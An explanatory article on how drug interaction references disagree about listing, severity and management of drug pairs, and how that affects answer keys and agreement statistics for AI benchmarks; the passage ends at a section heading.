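# Specifying correct model behavior when authoritative expert references disagree

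## Drug interaction references, benchmarks and answer keys

A drug interaction reference is a published list of interacting drugs, with a grade for how harmful each interaction could be and advice for clinicians on what to do about it. Pharmacists and doctors can check one before giving a patient two drugs together. Some references are free websites, and others are subscription products that hospitals build into their prescribing software. People who write safety tests for AI models need an answer key, and for questions about drug combinations a published reference is the obvious source. But the references often disagree, so whoever writes the key has to decide which answers to count as correct.

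Suppose a test asks a model whether a patient who takes dabigatran may also take atorvastatin. Dabigatran is an anticoagulant, which slows blood clotting to protect against stroke but makes bleeding easier. Atorvastatin is a statin, which lowers cholesterol. Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) looked this pair up in three references for *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*. Micromedex rated the interaction major and advised avoiding the combination, while Lexicomp and Drugs.com rated it minor, with no action needed. Whether "avoid" is the correct answer therefore depends on which reference the answer key follows.

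No severity rating has a majority for a second pair from the same comparison, apixaban and diclofenac. Apixaban is another anticoagulant, and diclofenac is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), like ibuprofen. Micromedex rates their interaction as major, Drugs.com as moderate and Lexicomp as minor.

*Drug-drug interactions of NOACs with comedication* covers 1,732 patients with an irregular heartbeat who took newer anticoagulants such as dabigatran and apixaban. Over a median of six years, 39% of them had at least one potential interaction, including 54% of those on dabigatran. Nearly 98% of the interactions were labeled "caution required", and only two out of 1,128 were contraindicated, meaning that the drugs should not be taken together. Most interactions a clinician would ask a model about are therefore in the middle of the severity scale, where the right answer is rarely to rule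 out the combination.

### What a drug interaction is

Merative's *Micromedex solutions drug interactions policy* defines an interaction as a clinically meaningful change in a patient's exposure or response to one drug because of another. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* (Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues, 2022) notes that strengthening a drug's effect can cause an adverse reaction, while weakening it can leave the illness untreated.

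The suspected cause of the interaction between dabigatran and statins is a protein called P-glycoprotein. *Watch for Statin Interactions With Dabigatran* (Hospital Pharmacist's Letter) describes it as a transporter that pumps drugs out of cells and into the gut, urine or bile. When a patient swallows dabigatran, the cells of the gut wall take up some of it, and the protein pumps part of that back into the gut. A second drug that blocks the pump, or competes for it, would let more dabigatran into the blood, and the patient would bleed more easily. *Association Between Statins Use and Major Bleeding* (de Burgos‐González, Cea‐Soriano and Huerta‐Álvarez, 2025) lists atorvastatin among the statins that may do this.

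That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it in patients is poor. In the trial *Coadministration of dabigatran etexilate and atorvastatin* (2009), 22 healthy volunteers took each drug alone and the two together, in random order. A blocked pump should raise exposure to dabigatran, but exposure was 18% lower when they also took atorvastatin, a change the investigators thought too small to matter clinically. *Potential interactions between direct oral anticoagulants and atorvastatin/simvastatin* (Wong, Warren-Gash and colleagues, 2025) used English medical records to compare about 70,000 people who took one of the newer anticoagulants with atorvastatin against people who took one with a statin that should not interact. It found no difference in bleeding, stroke or death. A second analysis in the same study found more bleeding among people who started an anticoagulant while already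 on atorvastatin, which the researchers attributed to patients' poor health around the time they start anticoagulants. It found no increase among people who added atorvastatin to an anticoagulant, which is the situation in the question above.

The Spanish study by de Burgos‐González and colleagues supports the same conclusion. People currently on an anticoagulant, whether or not they also took a statin, had 1.35 times the odds of a major bleed compared with non-users. For people on both an anticoagulant and a statin, the odds were 1.31 times those of people on neither. The confidence intervals are wide, so a modest effect is still possible, and earlier work had reported more bleeding when patients combined dabigatran with simvastatin or lovastatin. Still, for atorvastatin, the evidence fits "minor" much better than "major, avoid".

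Apixaban and diclofenac each promote bleeding, and the main concern is that they will do so more strongly together. A Danish study of 51,794 patients on anticoagulants, *Bleeding risk using non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs with anticoagulants after venous thromboembolism* (2025), found that the bleeding rate was about twice as high while patients were using an NSAID, and 3.3 times as high with diclofenac (95% confidence interval 1.82 to 5.97). Across all NSAIDs, this meant one additional bleed for every 36 patients treated for a year. The US Food and Drug Administration's label for apixaban also warns that chronic NSAID use raises the risk of bleeding.

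Those numbers make "minor" hard to defend, at least for tablets. Diclofenac also comes as a gel, and the form can affect the rating. For dabigatran, Drugs.com lists plain diclofenac as a major interaction and topical diclofenac as a moderate one. Shareef and colleagues did not analyse dose or route, so differences in either could explain some of the three-way split on apixaban.

### What the references rate

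Merative, formerly IBM Watson Health, owns Micromedex, and Wolters Kluwer publishes Lexicomp. Drugs.com is free to use. *Agreement of Different Drug-Drug Interaction Checkers for Proton Pump Inhibitors* (Carollo, Crisafulli and colleagues, 2024) credits its interaction checker to Cerner Multum. Other references are national. British prescribers use the British National Formulary (BNF), and the French medicines agency maintains the *Thesaurus*, the official interaction reference for French clinicians.

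A typical entry grades up to three things about a drug pair: severity, strength of evidence and management.

Severity is how bad the outcome could be. In the BNF, "severe" means a possible threat to life or permanent harm. In Micromedex, "major" is broader, covering interactions that may threaten life or require medical intervention to prevent serious effects. Elsevier's *What are Drug Interaction Severity Ratings?* applies "major" to pairs for which the clinician should act before or when the patient starts the combination, for example by adjusting the dose or monitoring more closely. An answer key that records only the word "major" doesn't show which definition applies.

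Strength of evidence is how certain it is that an interaction occurs. The BNF distinguishes interactions known from formal studies, from a handful of case reports and from theory alone. Micromedex has a comparable scale, while Drugs.com gives no evidence grade. Strength of evidence is independent of severity, since a thoroughly documented interaction can be trivial and a severe one may have been reported in only one patient. Some products still combine the two in one rating. The scheme in Wolters Kluwer's *Using the Interactions Module* gives the same overall risk rating, "moderate", to a major interaction with very limited support in the literature and to a moderate interaction with good support.

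Management is what the clinician should do. Shareef and colleagues sorted the advice in their three references into five kinds: no action, monitor, adjust the dose or regimen, use with caution, and avoid or substitute. Lexicomp bases its main rating on management. Wolters Kluwer defines the rating's letters by the recommended response: A (no known interaction), B (no action needed), C (monitor), D (consider changing the therapy) and X (avoid the combination).

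Management advice doesn't always follow from the severity rating, even within one reference. The Drugs.com page *Drug Interactions between apixaban and Celebrex* rates the combination of apixaban and celecoxib, another NSAID, as major, and the legend at the bottom of the page explains "major" as a combination to avoid. But the entry's advice to clinicians is to monitor closely and use caution. A model that says to avoid the combination because it is rated major has applied the legend correctly but contradicted the entry.

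A drug pair's absence from a reference is also hard to interpret. Merative's policy excludes several kinds of pair from Micromedex, including those that studies have found not to interact, those known only from laboratory or animal work, and those whose effect has no clinical relevance. So researchers may have tested and cleared a pair that is missing from Micromedex, or nobody may have studied it. Lexicomp, by contrast, gives an A rating to pairs where the data show no interaction. A test-writer who marks every pair missing from Micromedex as "safe" may have no evidence for some of those answers.

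### How a benchmark grades a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, or items, with an answer key. The model answers each item, a program or a human grader compares the answer with the key, and the results are combined into a score. People often call the key "ground truth", but that term overstates the key's authority when the correct answer is in dispute.

In the simplest drug interaction benchmark, a model answers yes or no to whether each pair of drugs interacts. Suppose the benchmark has 100 pairs and the answer key lists 20 as interacting. If a model flags 30 pairs, including 15 of those 20, it has missed 5 interactions, raised 15 false alarms and correctly left 65 pairs unflagged. Five standard metrics describe this result.

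| Metric | What it measures | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all items where model and key agree | (15 + 65) / 100 | 80% |
| Sensitivity (or recall) | Share of the key's interactions that the model flags | 15 / 20 | 75% |
| Specificity | Share of the key's harmless pairs that the model leaves alone | 65 / 80 | 81% |
| Precision | Share of the model's flags that the key confirms | 15 / 30 | 50% |
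| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, low if either is low | 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 / (0.50 + 0.75) | 0.60 |

Accuracy alone can be badly misleading here. A model that never flags anything would also score 80%, because 80 of the 100 pairs are harmless according to the key, but its sensitivity and F1 would be zero. Sensitivity matters a lot in a safety test because a missed interaction can hurt someone, but false alarms cause problems too. Merative cites a study in which physicians overrode 95% of the interaction alerts their software showed them, and clinicians who dismiss nearly every alert will eventually dismiss one that mattered.

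All five numbers in the table depend on the answer key, so changing the key's answers for a few drug pairs can change them all, even if the model's answers stay the same.

### Measuring agreement

The same arithmetic works for comparing two references. Suppose each flags 20 of 100 pairs, with 10 in common. They agree on those 10 and on the 70 that neither flags, so the observed agreement is 80%.

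That sounds respectable until one asks how much agreement would turn up by luck. If each reference flagged 20% of pairs at random, both would flag a given pair with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and neither would with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Chance alone gives 68% agreement. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the two references actually fill:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

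A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to three or more references.

If the first reference is the answer key, a model that reproduces the second one perfectly would score 80% accuracy, the same as a model that never flags anything. Its sensitivity and precision would both be 50%. It would appear to miss half of all dangerous combinations, even though its answers match a respected clinical source.

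A known weakness of kappa is that it depends heavily on how common each answer is. If each reference had flagged 50 pairs, with 40 in common, the observed agreement would still be 80%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would rise to 0.60. The statistician Kilem Gwet devised an alternative coefficient, AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently to give steadier results when most items fall into one category. In the original example, flags make up 20% of the ratings, so AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 and comes out at (0.80 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32), or about 0.71.

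So identical data can give 0.375 or 0.71 depending on the coefficient. The gap also appears in real comparisons. When Carollo and colleagues measured how far five interaction checkers agreed on which drugs interact with common stomach-acid medicines, AC1 ranged from 0.23 to 0.27 and Fleiss' kappa from 0.02 to 0.06. Both ranges indicate low agreement, but a kappa from one study cannot be compared directly with an AC1 from another.

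### What the key has to decide

A benchmark that includes dabigatran with atorvastatin needs an answer for that pair, and no answer is neutral. If the key follows Micromedex, it rewards a model for warning patients off a useful statin on weak evidence. Following Lexicomp avoids that problem but rewards a model for calling the serious bleeding risk of apixaban with diclofenac minor. A rule of always trusting the stricter source, or always the milder one, therefore gets one of the two pairs wrong.

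A majority vote settles the first pair but not the second. The makers could accept any answer that some reference supports, but then a model that picks a severity rating for apixaban and diclofenac at random from minor, moderate and major would always be marked correct. They could drop disputed pairs, but then the benchmark would measure performance only where a clinician would find the same answer in any reference. Or they could require the model to report that the references differ, which rewards acknowledging the dispute but penalizes a model that weighs the trial evidence and gives the patient a definite answer.

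## How far drug interaction references disagree

In several comparisons, more than half of the drug pairs listed by at least one reference appear in only one, so the makers of a benchmark would lose many pairs if they dropped the disputed ones. The effect on an answer key depends on whether the references disagree about listing a pair at all, about how severe the interaction is, or about what the clinician should do. It also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers chose to count.

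### Which pairs the references list

The largest comparison is by Fung, Kapusnik-Uner and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of three commercial knowledge bases for detection of drug-drug interactions*. They compared the interaction tables of First DataBank, Micromedex and Multum, three American products for prescribing software. Together the tables held 8.6 million drug pairs, of which 79% were in only one table and 5% were in all three. The count is high because it treats each strength and form of a drug separately, so one interaction between two ingredients can produce dozens of pairs.

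Some of the mismatch is due to differences in size. First DataBank had 1.6 million pairs, Micromedex had 4.5 million, and Multum had 4.8 million. Even if both larger tables had contained every First DataBank pair, the three-way overlap could not have exceeded 19%.

Kontsioti and colleagues found nearly the same proportions when they compared references from different countries. The BNF, the French *Thesaurus* and Micromedex together listed 121,351 pairs of ingredients, with 78% in only one reference and 5.7% in all three. Part of this gap comes from differences in drug coverage. Micromedex covered almost twice as many ingredients as either of the others, which include only medicines licensed in their own countries. Among the 690 ingredients that all three references covered, the share of pairs in all three rose to 15.6%, and the share in only one fell to 56%. Between the BNF and Micromedex,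 the poorer a pair's evidence grade in one, the more often it was missing from the other.

Full tables include many combinations that doctors hardly ever prescribe. Two studies looked at the drugs that patients actually take, and overlap in both was higher than across the full tables but still low. Shareef and colleagues used 130 prescriptions containing an anticoagulant from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates. In *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis*, Hecker, Frahm and colleagues (2022) checked the medication lists of 627 German patients in Drugs.com, the British reference Stockley's and the Swiss reference MediQ.

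| Comparison | References | Pairs in any reference | In only one | In all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fung and colleagues | First DataBank, Micromedex, Multum | 8.6 million | 79% | 5% |
| Kontsioti and colleagues, all drugs | BNF, *Thesaurus*, Micromedex | 121,351 | 78% | 5.7% |
| Kontsioti and colleagues, shared drugs | BNF, *Thesaurus*, Micromedex | 44,719 | 56% | 15.6% |
| Shareef and colleagues | Micromedex, Lexicomp, Drugs.com | 1,143 | 70% | 9.4% |
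| Hecker and colleagues | Stockley's, Drugs.com, MediQ | 1,684 | 53% | 18.9% |

All of these figures count each drug pair once, however many patients take it. Agreement is higher when common combinations count more. *Potential drug-drug interaction risks of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors in outpatients* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) screened 3,476 prescriptions from a Beijing hospital, each containing an SSRI, the most widely prescribed kind of antidepressant. Micromedex flagged 939 interactions and Lexicomp flagged 1,335. Both flagged 856 of the same interactions, about 60% of everything that either reference flagged.

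The same data show how a few editorial decisions can produce many disagreements. Lexicomp flagged 479 interactions that Micromedex did not, and 364 of them paired an SSRI with either a drug that lowers blood sugar or a calcium channel blocker, a type of blood pressure drug. Counting each pair as a separate disagreement will exaggerate how many editorial decisions differ.

### Pairs that no reference lists

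The overlap figures above exclude pairs that no reference lists. But a benchmark needs some harmless combinations, because otherwise a model could score perfectly by flagging everything, and the references mostly agree on which combinations are harmless.

In *Categorical Analysis of Database Consistency in Reporting Drug–Drug Interactions for Cardiovascular Diseases*, Suciu, Ardelean and colleagues (2024) paired cardiovascular drugs with drugs for other conditions and looked up 19,652 combinations on two free websites, Drugs.com and WebMD. They included combinations for which neither site listed an interaction. The sites gave the same answer for 77% of the combinations, but nine out of ten of those matching answers were "no interaction found". At least one site had a warning for 5,902 combinations, and the two sites gave the same severity for 1,419 of these, or 24%.

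Both percentages are correct. The 77% figure is the better guide for a benchmark that draws drug pairs at random, and the 24% figure is better for one that draws them from a list of known interactions.

Agreement coefficients are meant to correct for chance agreement, but they don't fix this problem. In the earlier example, the two references each flag 20 pairs and have 10 in common. They disagree about 20 pairs, however many harmless pairs a researcher adds.

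| Pairs counted | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 30 that at least one reference flags | 33% | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| Those 30 and 70 that neither flags | 80% | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Those 30 and 970 that neither flags | 98% | 0.49 | 0.98 |

With AC1, the researcher can get anything from active disagreement to near-perfect agreement without changing any entry in either reference. Kappa is less sensitive to very large numbers of harmless pairs, but it also changes sign between the first and second rows.

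The same problem occurs in real studies. Carollo and colleagues compared five interaction checkers on proton pump inhibitors, the stomach-acid medicines mentioned earlier, and every AC1 score between two checkers was below zero. The lowest was −0.77, for the Italian checker INTERCheck WEB and the American Epocrates on the drug pantoprazole. That score cannot have been calculated from all 421 drugs in the pantoprazole comparison. INTERCheck WEB listed 278 of them and Epocrates 69, so even if no drug had appeared on both lists, 74 would have appeared on neither, and AC1 would have been about −0.6. A score of −0.77 is possible only if the calculation dropped the drugs that neither checker listed, as in the first row of the table. The two checkers do disagree a lot, but the score overstates how much.

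In the five-way comparison of the same medicines, the gap between AC1 and Fleiss' kappa has another cause, the way each statistic estimates chance agreement. The checkers together listed 518 drugs for omeprazole, and each listed 34% of them on average. The published scores imply that, on average, two checkers gave the same verdict on roughly 58% of the drugs. Chance agreement is 55% under kappa's formula and 45% under AC1's, so the checkers' agreement is barely above chance by kappa and modestly above it by AC1.

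The choice of coefficient can reverse a ranking. *A comparison of five different drug-drug interaction checkers* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2025), by the same Beijing team, repeated the design for SSRIs with four of the same five checkers. AC1 ranged from 0.16 to 0.24, slightly below the 0.23 to 0.27 for the stomach-acid medicines. But all five checkers listed 13% of the 1,190 drugs in the fluoxetine comparison, against 6% for omeprazole. Raw agreement works out at about 58% for both. Fleiss' kappa, calculated from the published fluoxetine figures, is about 0.14, against 0.06 for omeprazole. So the checkers agree better on omeprazole according to AC1 but better on fluoxetine according to kappa.

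An average across many drugs can also hide large differences between classes. Suciu and colleagues report an overall kappa of 0.36 for cardiovascular drugs paired with other medicines, but kappas for particular combinations of drug classes range from below zero to a perfect 1. The raw counts for the drugs in question are more useful to someone writing an answer key than any published coefficient.

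### How severe the interaction is

In the largest study, references agreed more about how severe interactions are than about which ones to list. Fung and colleagues found more agreement than disagreement in the severity rankings, especially for contraindicated pairs, and concluded that earlier studies had overstated the disagreement. But they excluded interactions rated minor, which removed one way the references could have differed.

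Later studies are less encouraging. Of the 6,970 pairs that Kontsioti and colleagues found in all three of their references, Micromedex put 82% in its two highest grades, the *Thesaurus* put 52% in its two highest, and the BNF rated 43% "severe". All three gave one of these critical ratings to 25% of the pairs. If they had assigned critical ratings independently at these rates, all three would have done so for about 19%, so the observed agreement is only a little better than chance. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the BNF, which lists the severity as unknown for about two-thirds of all its interactions. A pair it doesn't rate "severe" may be one of these.

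Shareef and colleagues compared severity ratings for the 107 drug pairs that Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com all listed. The three references gave the same rating to 39 pairs (36%), and kappa was 0.16. That kappa implies that two of the three agreed on nearly all the remaining pairs, and that all three differed on only about six. Dabigatran with atorvastatin, where one reference differs from the other two, is therefore much more typical than apixaban with diclofenac, where all three differ.

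Micromedex often rates interactions as more severe than other references do. It rated 65 of the 107 pairs major, compared with 24 for Drugs.com and 17 for Lexicomp. The Beijing prescription study compared severity ratings for 32 pairs that both Micromedex and Lexicomp listed, and only 5 matched. Micromedex rated the other 27 major, while Lexicomp rated them moderate or minor. Outside those 32 pairs, Lexicomp's rating is sometimes higher. For the antidepressant escitalopram with the anti-nausea drug domperidone, Lexicomp gives its highest rating and Micromedex gives its second highest.

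Kappa for those 32 pairs was 0.034, so the two references agreed barely more often than expected by chance. The mismatches all go in one direction, though, whereas random ratings would differ in both. Xu and colleagues matched Micromedex's severity grades to Lexicomp's management letters, counting a "C" (monitor) as moderate. But an interaction rated major in Micromedex may still need only monitoring, in which case the two ratings are compatible.

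A test-writer probably couldn't fix the problem by moving every Micromedex rating down a grade, because the references also disagree about which interactions are worse than others. If Micromedex were just stricter, all the references would rank the pairs in roughly the same order of severity. But in the anticoagulant study, the rank correlation was only about 0.28 between Micromedex and each of the other two references, and 0.48 between Lexicomp and Drugs.com.

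References other than Micromedex also disagree with each other. Among the German patients with multiple sclerosis, 318 drug pairs were listed in all three references (Drugs.com, Stockley's and MediQ), but only 55 had the same severity rating in all three. Drugs.com and Stockley's matched on 60% of the pairs they shared. Each matched MediQ on less than a quarter, because MediQ usually gave lower ratings. Stockley's rated 110 pairs as severe that MediQ rated as mild. One was ibuprofen with baclofen, a muscle relaxant, a combination that Drugs.com did not list.

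### What the clinician should do

Drug interaction references don't seem to agree on management advice any better than on severity, and they may agree less. Benchmark makers therefore probably can't avoid the disagreement by grading models on management instead, even though that is what affects the patient.

In the anticoagulant study, all three references gave the same kind of advice for 35 of the 107 shared pairs, almost as many as the 39 with matching severity. Thirty of those 35 were "monitor". But kappa was only 0.06 for advice, compared with 0.16 for severity. Part of this difference may come from how the researchers coded the advice. For digoxin with amiodarone, two heart drugs, Micromedex and Drugs.com advise reducing the dose, and Lexicomp advises "therapy modification". The researchers counted therapy modification as "avoid or substitute", so they recorded this pair as a disagreement.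 But reducing a dose is one way to modify a therapy, so the three references may be recommending the same thing. Shareef and colleagues acknowledge that their categories could have affected the agreement scores in this way.

Kontsioti and colleagues compared the advice for the 6,970 shared pairs, partly by hand and partly with a text classifier. The references agreed fairly well on when to monitor the patient, adjust the dose or space the doses apart. They agreed poorly on when to stop one drug and wait for it to clear before starting the other, and on "use with caution", which the BNF and the *Thesaurus* never applied to the same pair. The disagreement over "use with caution" seems minor, because the phrase hardly tells a clinician what to do. The BNF gave no management advice for 56% of the shared pairs, which is a larger obstacle for an answer key.

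Beckett, Martin and colleagues (2020) looked up 159 interactions between medicines and drugs of abuse, such as cocaine and cannabis, in seven references and measured how often each reference matched the majority. For the six references with enough entries to compare, the match ranged from 31% to 87% on severity and from 15% to 71% on the recommended course of action. Four of the six matched the majority less often on action than on severity, including Lexicomp, which fell from 83% to 42%. The other two matched it more often on action. Some of these percentages are based on very few interactions, since one reference had only seven entries and none covered even half of the 159.

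### The most dangerous combinations

The best evidence of agreement concerns a short list of high-priority interactions that experts drew up for the US government's health technology office. Fung and colleagues ran this list and the three commercial tables on a set of real prescriptions. Each table covered 99.8% to 99.9% of the list's alerts, but the tables differed widely in how many other alerts they produced. First DataBank would have raised 25 alerts per 1,000 prescriptions, Multum 84 and Micromedex 145. All three companies therefore recognise a core of dangerous combinations, and they disagree mostly about the much larger number of interactions outside it.

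Other studies seem to contradict this. In the multiple sclerosis study, 336 pairs were rated severe by at least one reference, but only 6 by all three. An American comparison from 2001, *Concordance of Severity Ratings Provided in Four Drug Interaction Compendia* (2004), had a similar result. According to a news report on it, *Compendia disagree on drug-drug interactions*, 406 pairs were put in the most serious category by at least one of the four references, but only 9 by all four.

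Most of the contradiction comes from the different starting points. The government list starts with combinations that experts already considered dangerous. The other two studies start with every pair that any single reference calls severe, so one reference with a low threshold can add hundreds of pairs that the others don't rate as severe. A reference with a high threshold limits how many pairs can be unanimous. MediQ rated only ten pairs severe in the whole multiple sclerosis study, so at most ten could have had unanimous support, and the six that did are a respectable share.

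The references disagree even about severe interactions. Of the pairs that the BNF rates as severe, about 48% had one of the two highest ratings in Micromedex, and only 19% did in the *Thesaurus*. Micromedex also had no entry for the combination of tadalafil, an erectile dysfunction drug, and voriconazole, an antifungal that raises the amount of tadalafil in the body. Benchmark makers without a subscription may miss more interactions if they rely on free data sources. In *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* (2015), two public sources covered about 60% of a list of 360 critical pairs, while the commercial Multum covered 91%.

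A test-writer can be fairly confident in an answer key for a few notorious drug combinations, but these are a small share of the combinations clinicians see.

### Whether the ratings predict harm

None of the comparisons above checked the ratings against patient outcomes, so references that agree might share a mistake, and a reference that differs from all the others might be right.

Most research on actual harm from drug interactions has not compared references. *Prevalence of clinically manifested drug interactions in hospitalized patients* (2020) reviewed ten studies of interactions that had visibly affected patients in hospital, and none used more than one interaction database. The many reports of suspected side effects are a poor way to settle disputes between references. *A reference set of clinically relevant adverse drug-drug interactions* (2022) tested three statistical methods for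 finding interactions in the reports that the US Food and Drug Administration collects, measuring how often each method scored a known interaction above a harmless combination. The results were 0.42, 0.50 and 0.57, where 0.5 is what chance would produce.

The most useful recent evidence comes from *The risk and cost of drug-drug interactions in an older population* (Hughes, Bennett and Cahir, 2025), a study of 782 people aged 65 or over who had been taking at least two drugs before an emergency admission to a Dublin hospital. An adverse drug reaction led to 353 of the admissions, and the other patients were the comparison group. The researchers checked each patient's medicines against 28,225 drug pairs whose interactions the BNF and Stockley's rate as severe.

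After adjustment for other differences between the patients, the odds that an admission was due to a drug reaction were almost the same for people with at least one severe pair as for people with none (1.02 times as high, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.28). But for severe pairs that increase bleeding, commonly aspirin with warfarin or aspirin with apixaban, the odds were 1.83 times as high (1.35 to 2.44).

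The study does not show that most severe ratings are wrong. Doctors who know about a warning may monitor the patient more closely or lower the dose, and if this prevents harm, the warning will look unnecessary in the data. The study also counted admissions for any drug reaction, whether or not the severe pair had caused it, which would dilute a real effect. And because Hughes and colleagues combined the two references into one list, their results cannot show whether the BNF or Stockley's is the better guide. The bleeding result does show that one group of severe ratings tracks harm in patients, which the average across all severe pairs does not reveal.

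## Why the references disagree, and when a disagreement is an error

Two references can rate a drug pair differently without disagreeing about any fact. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* (Coumau, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) compared Lexicomp, Pharmavista and MediQ, three references that Swiss clinicians use. About 900 interactions appeared in at least two of the three, and the references gave conflicting accounts of the mechanism for only 16 of them. Yet their agreement on the level of risk was little better than chance (kappa 0.13). Most of the conflict therefore comes from editors' decisions about what to list, how to grade it and what to advise, rather than from the pharmacology.

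*Countrywide prevalence of critical drug interactions in Hungarian outpatients* (Somogyi-Végh, Ludányi and colleagues, 2019) lists the reasons earlier research had proposed for disagreements between references, including inconsistent terms, legal worries and slow updates. Sorting the causes by what would resolve the disagreement is more useful for someone writing an answer key. A disagreement about one drug pair can have several kinds of cause at once.

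| Kind | What differs | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | One reference lists the pair and the other has no entry | Look for a recorded finding that the drugs do not interact. Without one, the second reference has given no answer |
| Wording | The references use a grade such as "major" differently | Replace each grade with its definition and the advice in the entry. See whether a conflict remains |
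| Evidence threshold | The editors accept the same facts but require different amounts of proof | Check whether both describe the evidence in the same way |
| Purpose | The editors agree on the risk but not on whether to show a warning | Compare what each reference is for and what its policy leaves out |
| Late updating | One reference has not taken in newer evidence | Compare editions with the same cut-off date |
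| Missing patient facts | Each rating assumes a different dose, product or patient | Add the missing fact and see whether the answers converge |
| Scientific uncertainty | The studies conflict or are too weak to decide | Rule out the other six, then check the studies themselves |

### What "major" means

The three references also give three different severity ratings for the interaction between diclofenac and rivaroxaban, another of the newer anticoagulants. As with apixaban, the ratings range from major in Micromedex to minor in Lexicomp. Yet in the data from Shareef and colleagues, the advice in all three is to monitor the patient.

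The published definitions help explain how that can happen. Kontsioti and colleagues collected the definitions from the BNF, Micromedex and the French *Thesaurus*, and Somogyi-Végh and colleagues collected the rest. Janusmed is a Swedish reference, and ORCA is a classification from a handbook by the pharmacists Hansten and Horn.

| Reference | Highest grades | Middle grades | Lowest grades |
|---|---|---|---|
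| BNF | Severe: may threaten life or do permanent harm | Moderate: could cause considerable distress or partly incapacitate the patient | Mild: unlikely to worry or incapacitate most patients |
| Micromedex | Contraindicated: do not use together. Major: may threaten life or require intervention to prevent serious effects | Moderate: may worsen the patient's condition or require a change in treatment | Minor: limited effects, usually no major change in treatment |
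| *Thesaurus* | Contraindicated. Not recommended | Precautions for use | Take into consideration |
| Drugs.com | Major: avoid, because the risk outweighs the benefit | Moderate: usually avoid, use only in special circumstances | Minor: assess the risk, consider an alternative or monitor |
| Janusmed | D: best avoided | C: manageable, for example by adjusting the dose. B: outcome uncertain or variable | A: no clinical relevance |
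| ORCA | 1: contraindicated. 2: use only in special circumstances | 3: assess the risk and act if needed | 4: minimal risk. 5: evidence suggests no interaction |

The BNF's grades describe what could happen to the patient, those of Drugs.com and ORCA mostly describe what the clinician should do, and Micromedex's mix the two. An interaction that could put someone in hospital for a few days, followed by a full recovery, could correctly be graded moderate in the BNF, because it neither threatens life nor does permanent harm, and major in Micromedex, because doctors have to step in to prevent something serious. A severity scale printed in *Pharmacological Interactions of Epinephrine at Concentrations Used in Dental Anesthesiology* also allows "major" for an increased risk of unintended pregnancy, which the BNF's definition doesn't clearly cover.

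The mismatch between legend and advice for apixaban with celecoxib is common. Drugs.com defines a moderate interaction as one to "usually avoid". Shareef and colleagues checked hospital prescriptions and found 1,299 Drugs.com warnings. Of these, 1,083 were for moderate interactions, and 1,048 of the 1,299 advised monitoring. Even if the 251 warnings with other advice were all moderate, at least 832 of the moderate warnings (77%) advised monitoring. A test-writer therefore has to read the entries as well as the legend.

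Philosophers call a dispute about how to use a word "metalinguistic". Two people who agree on Sarah's height can still disagree about whether she is "tall". Allen and Groth (2025) looked for such disputes among the apparent errors of language models in *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements*. They took 250 statements from Wikidata, a public database, and had nine models judge each one against a Wikipedia text. On average the models rejected 25% of the statements, which an ordinary benchmark would count as errors. A model acting as judge then read the models' explanations and classed about two-fifths of the rejections as disagreements about meaning. For example, one model denied that chocolate is "made from" sugar because the text described sugar as something people add to chocolate.

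The models date from 2024 and no human checked the judge's decisions, so two-fifths is only a rough estimate. But the two kinds of disagreement need different remedies, because correcting a fact won't settle a dispute about what a word means. A benchmark question about whether an interaction is "major" should define the term.

Researchers can also create verbal disagreements by converting different scales to a common one. Coumau and colleagues had to convert Lexicomp's five grades, Pharmavista's six and MediQ's four to high, moderate and low. Their conversion counts "monitor therapy" in Lexicomp as moderate but "monitoring (as a precaution)" in Pharmavista as low, so the two references can count as disagreeing when both advise monitoring. The conversion also assigns low risk to any combination with MediQ's symbol for one it has not described yet.

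### Pairs with no entry

A drug combination can be dangerous even if a reference doesn't list it. Acenocoumarol and phenprocoumon are both vitamin K antagonists, anticoagulants of the same type as warfarin, and a patient should not take them together. MediQ includes combinations of this kind, but Pharmavista leaves them out because its editors consider it implausible that anyone would prescribe them. An answer key that treated a missing Pharmavista entry as "safe" would reward a model for approving this combination.

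Checking a second source doesn't solve the problem. Of the 360 critical drug pairs in *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank*, 88 were missing from both public sources. One was the antifungal ketoconazole with the ergot drug ergonovine.

There is little recorded evidence that specific pairs of drugs do not interact. ORCA has a class for such pairs, and *The curse and blessing of abundance* mentions a collection by Assiri and colleagues that covers 200 drugs. Benchmark makers who need harmless combinations would do better to start from records like these than from pairs a reference doesn't list.

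Some references omit an interaction because of what they are designed to do. Clonidine and propranolol both lower blood pressure, but if a patient taking both stops clonidine, their blood pressure may rise. A handbook can explain this. Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues (2013) report in *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* that prescribing software cannot warn about it, because the alerts depend on drugs that a patient is taking together.

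More often, references with different purposes differ in how much they include. Kontsioti and colleagues suggest that commercial publishers may list too many interactions because an omission could have legal consequences. Hospitals want few enough alerts that doctors will still read them. A model answering a direct question doesn't interrupt anyone, so an answer key based on a reference designed to limit alerts may leave out information the user would want.

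### How much evidence, and how recent

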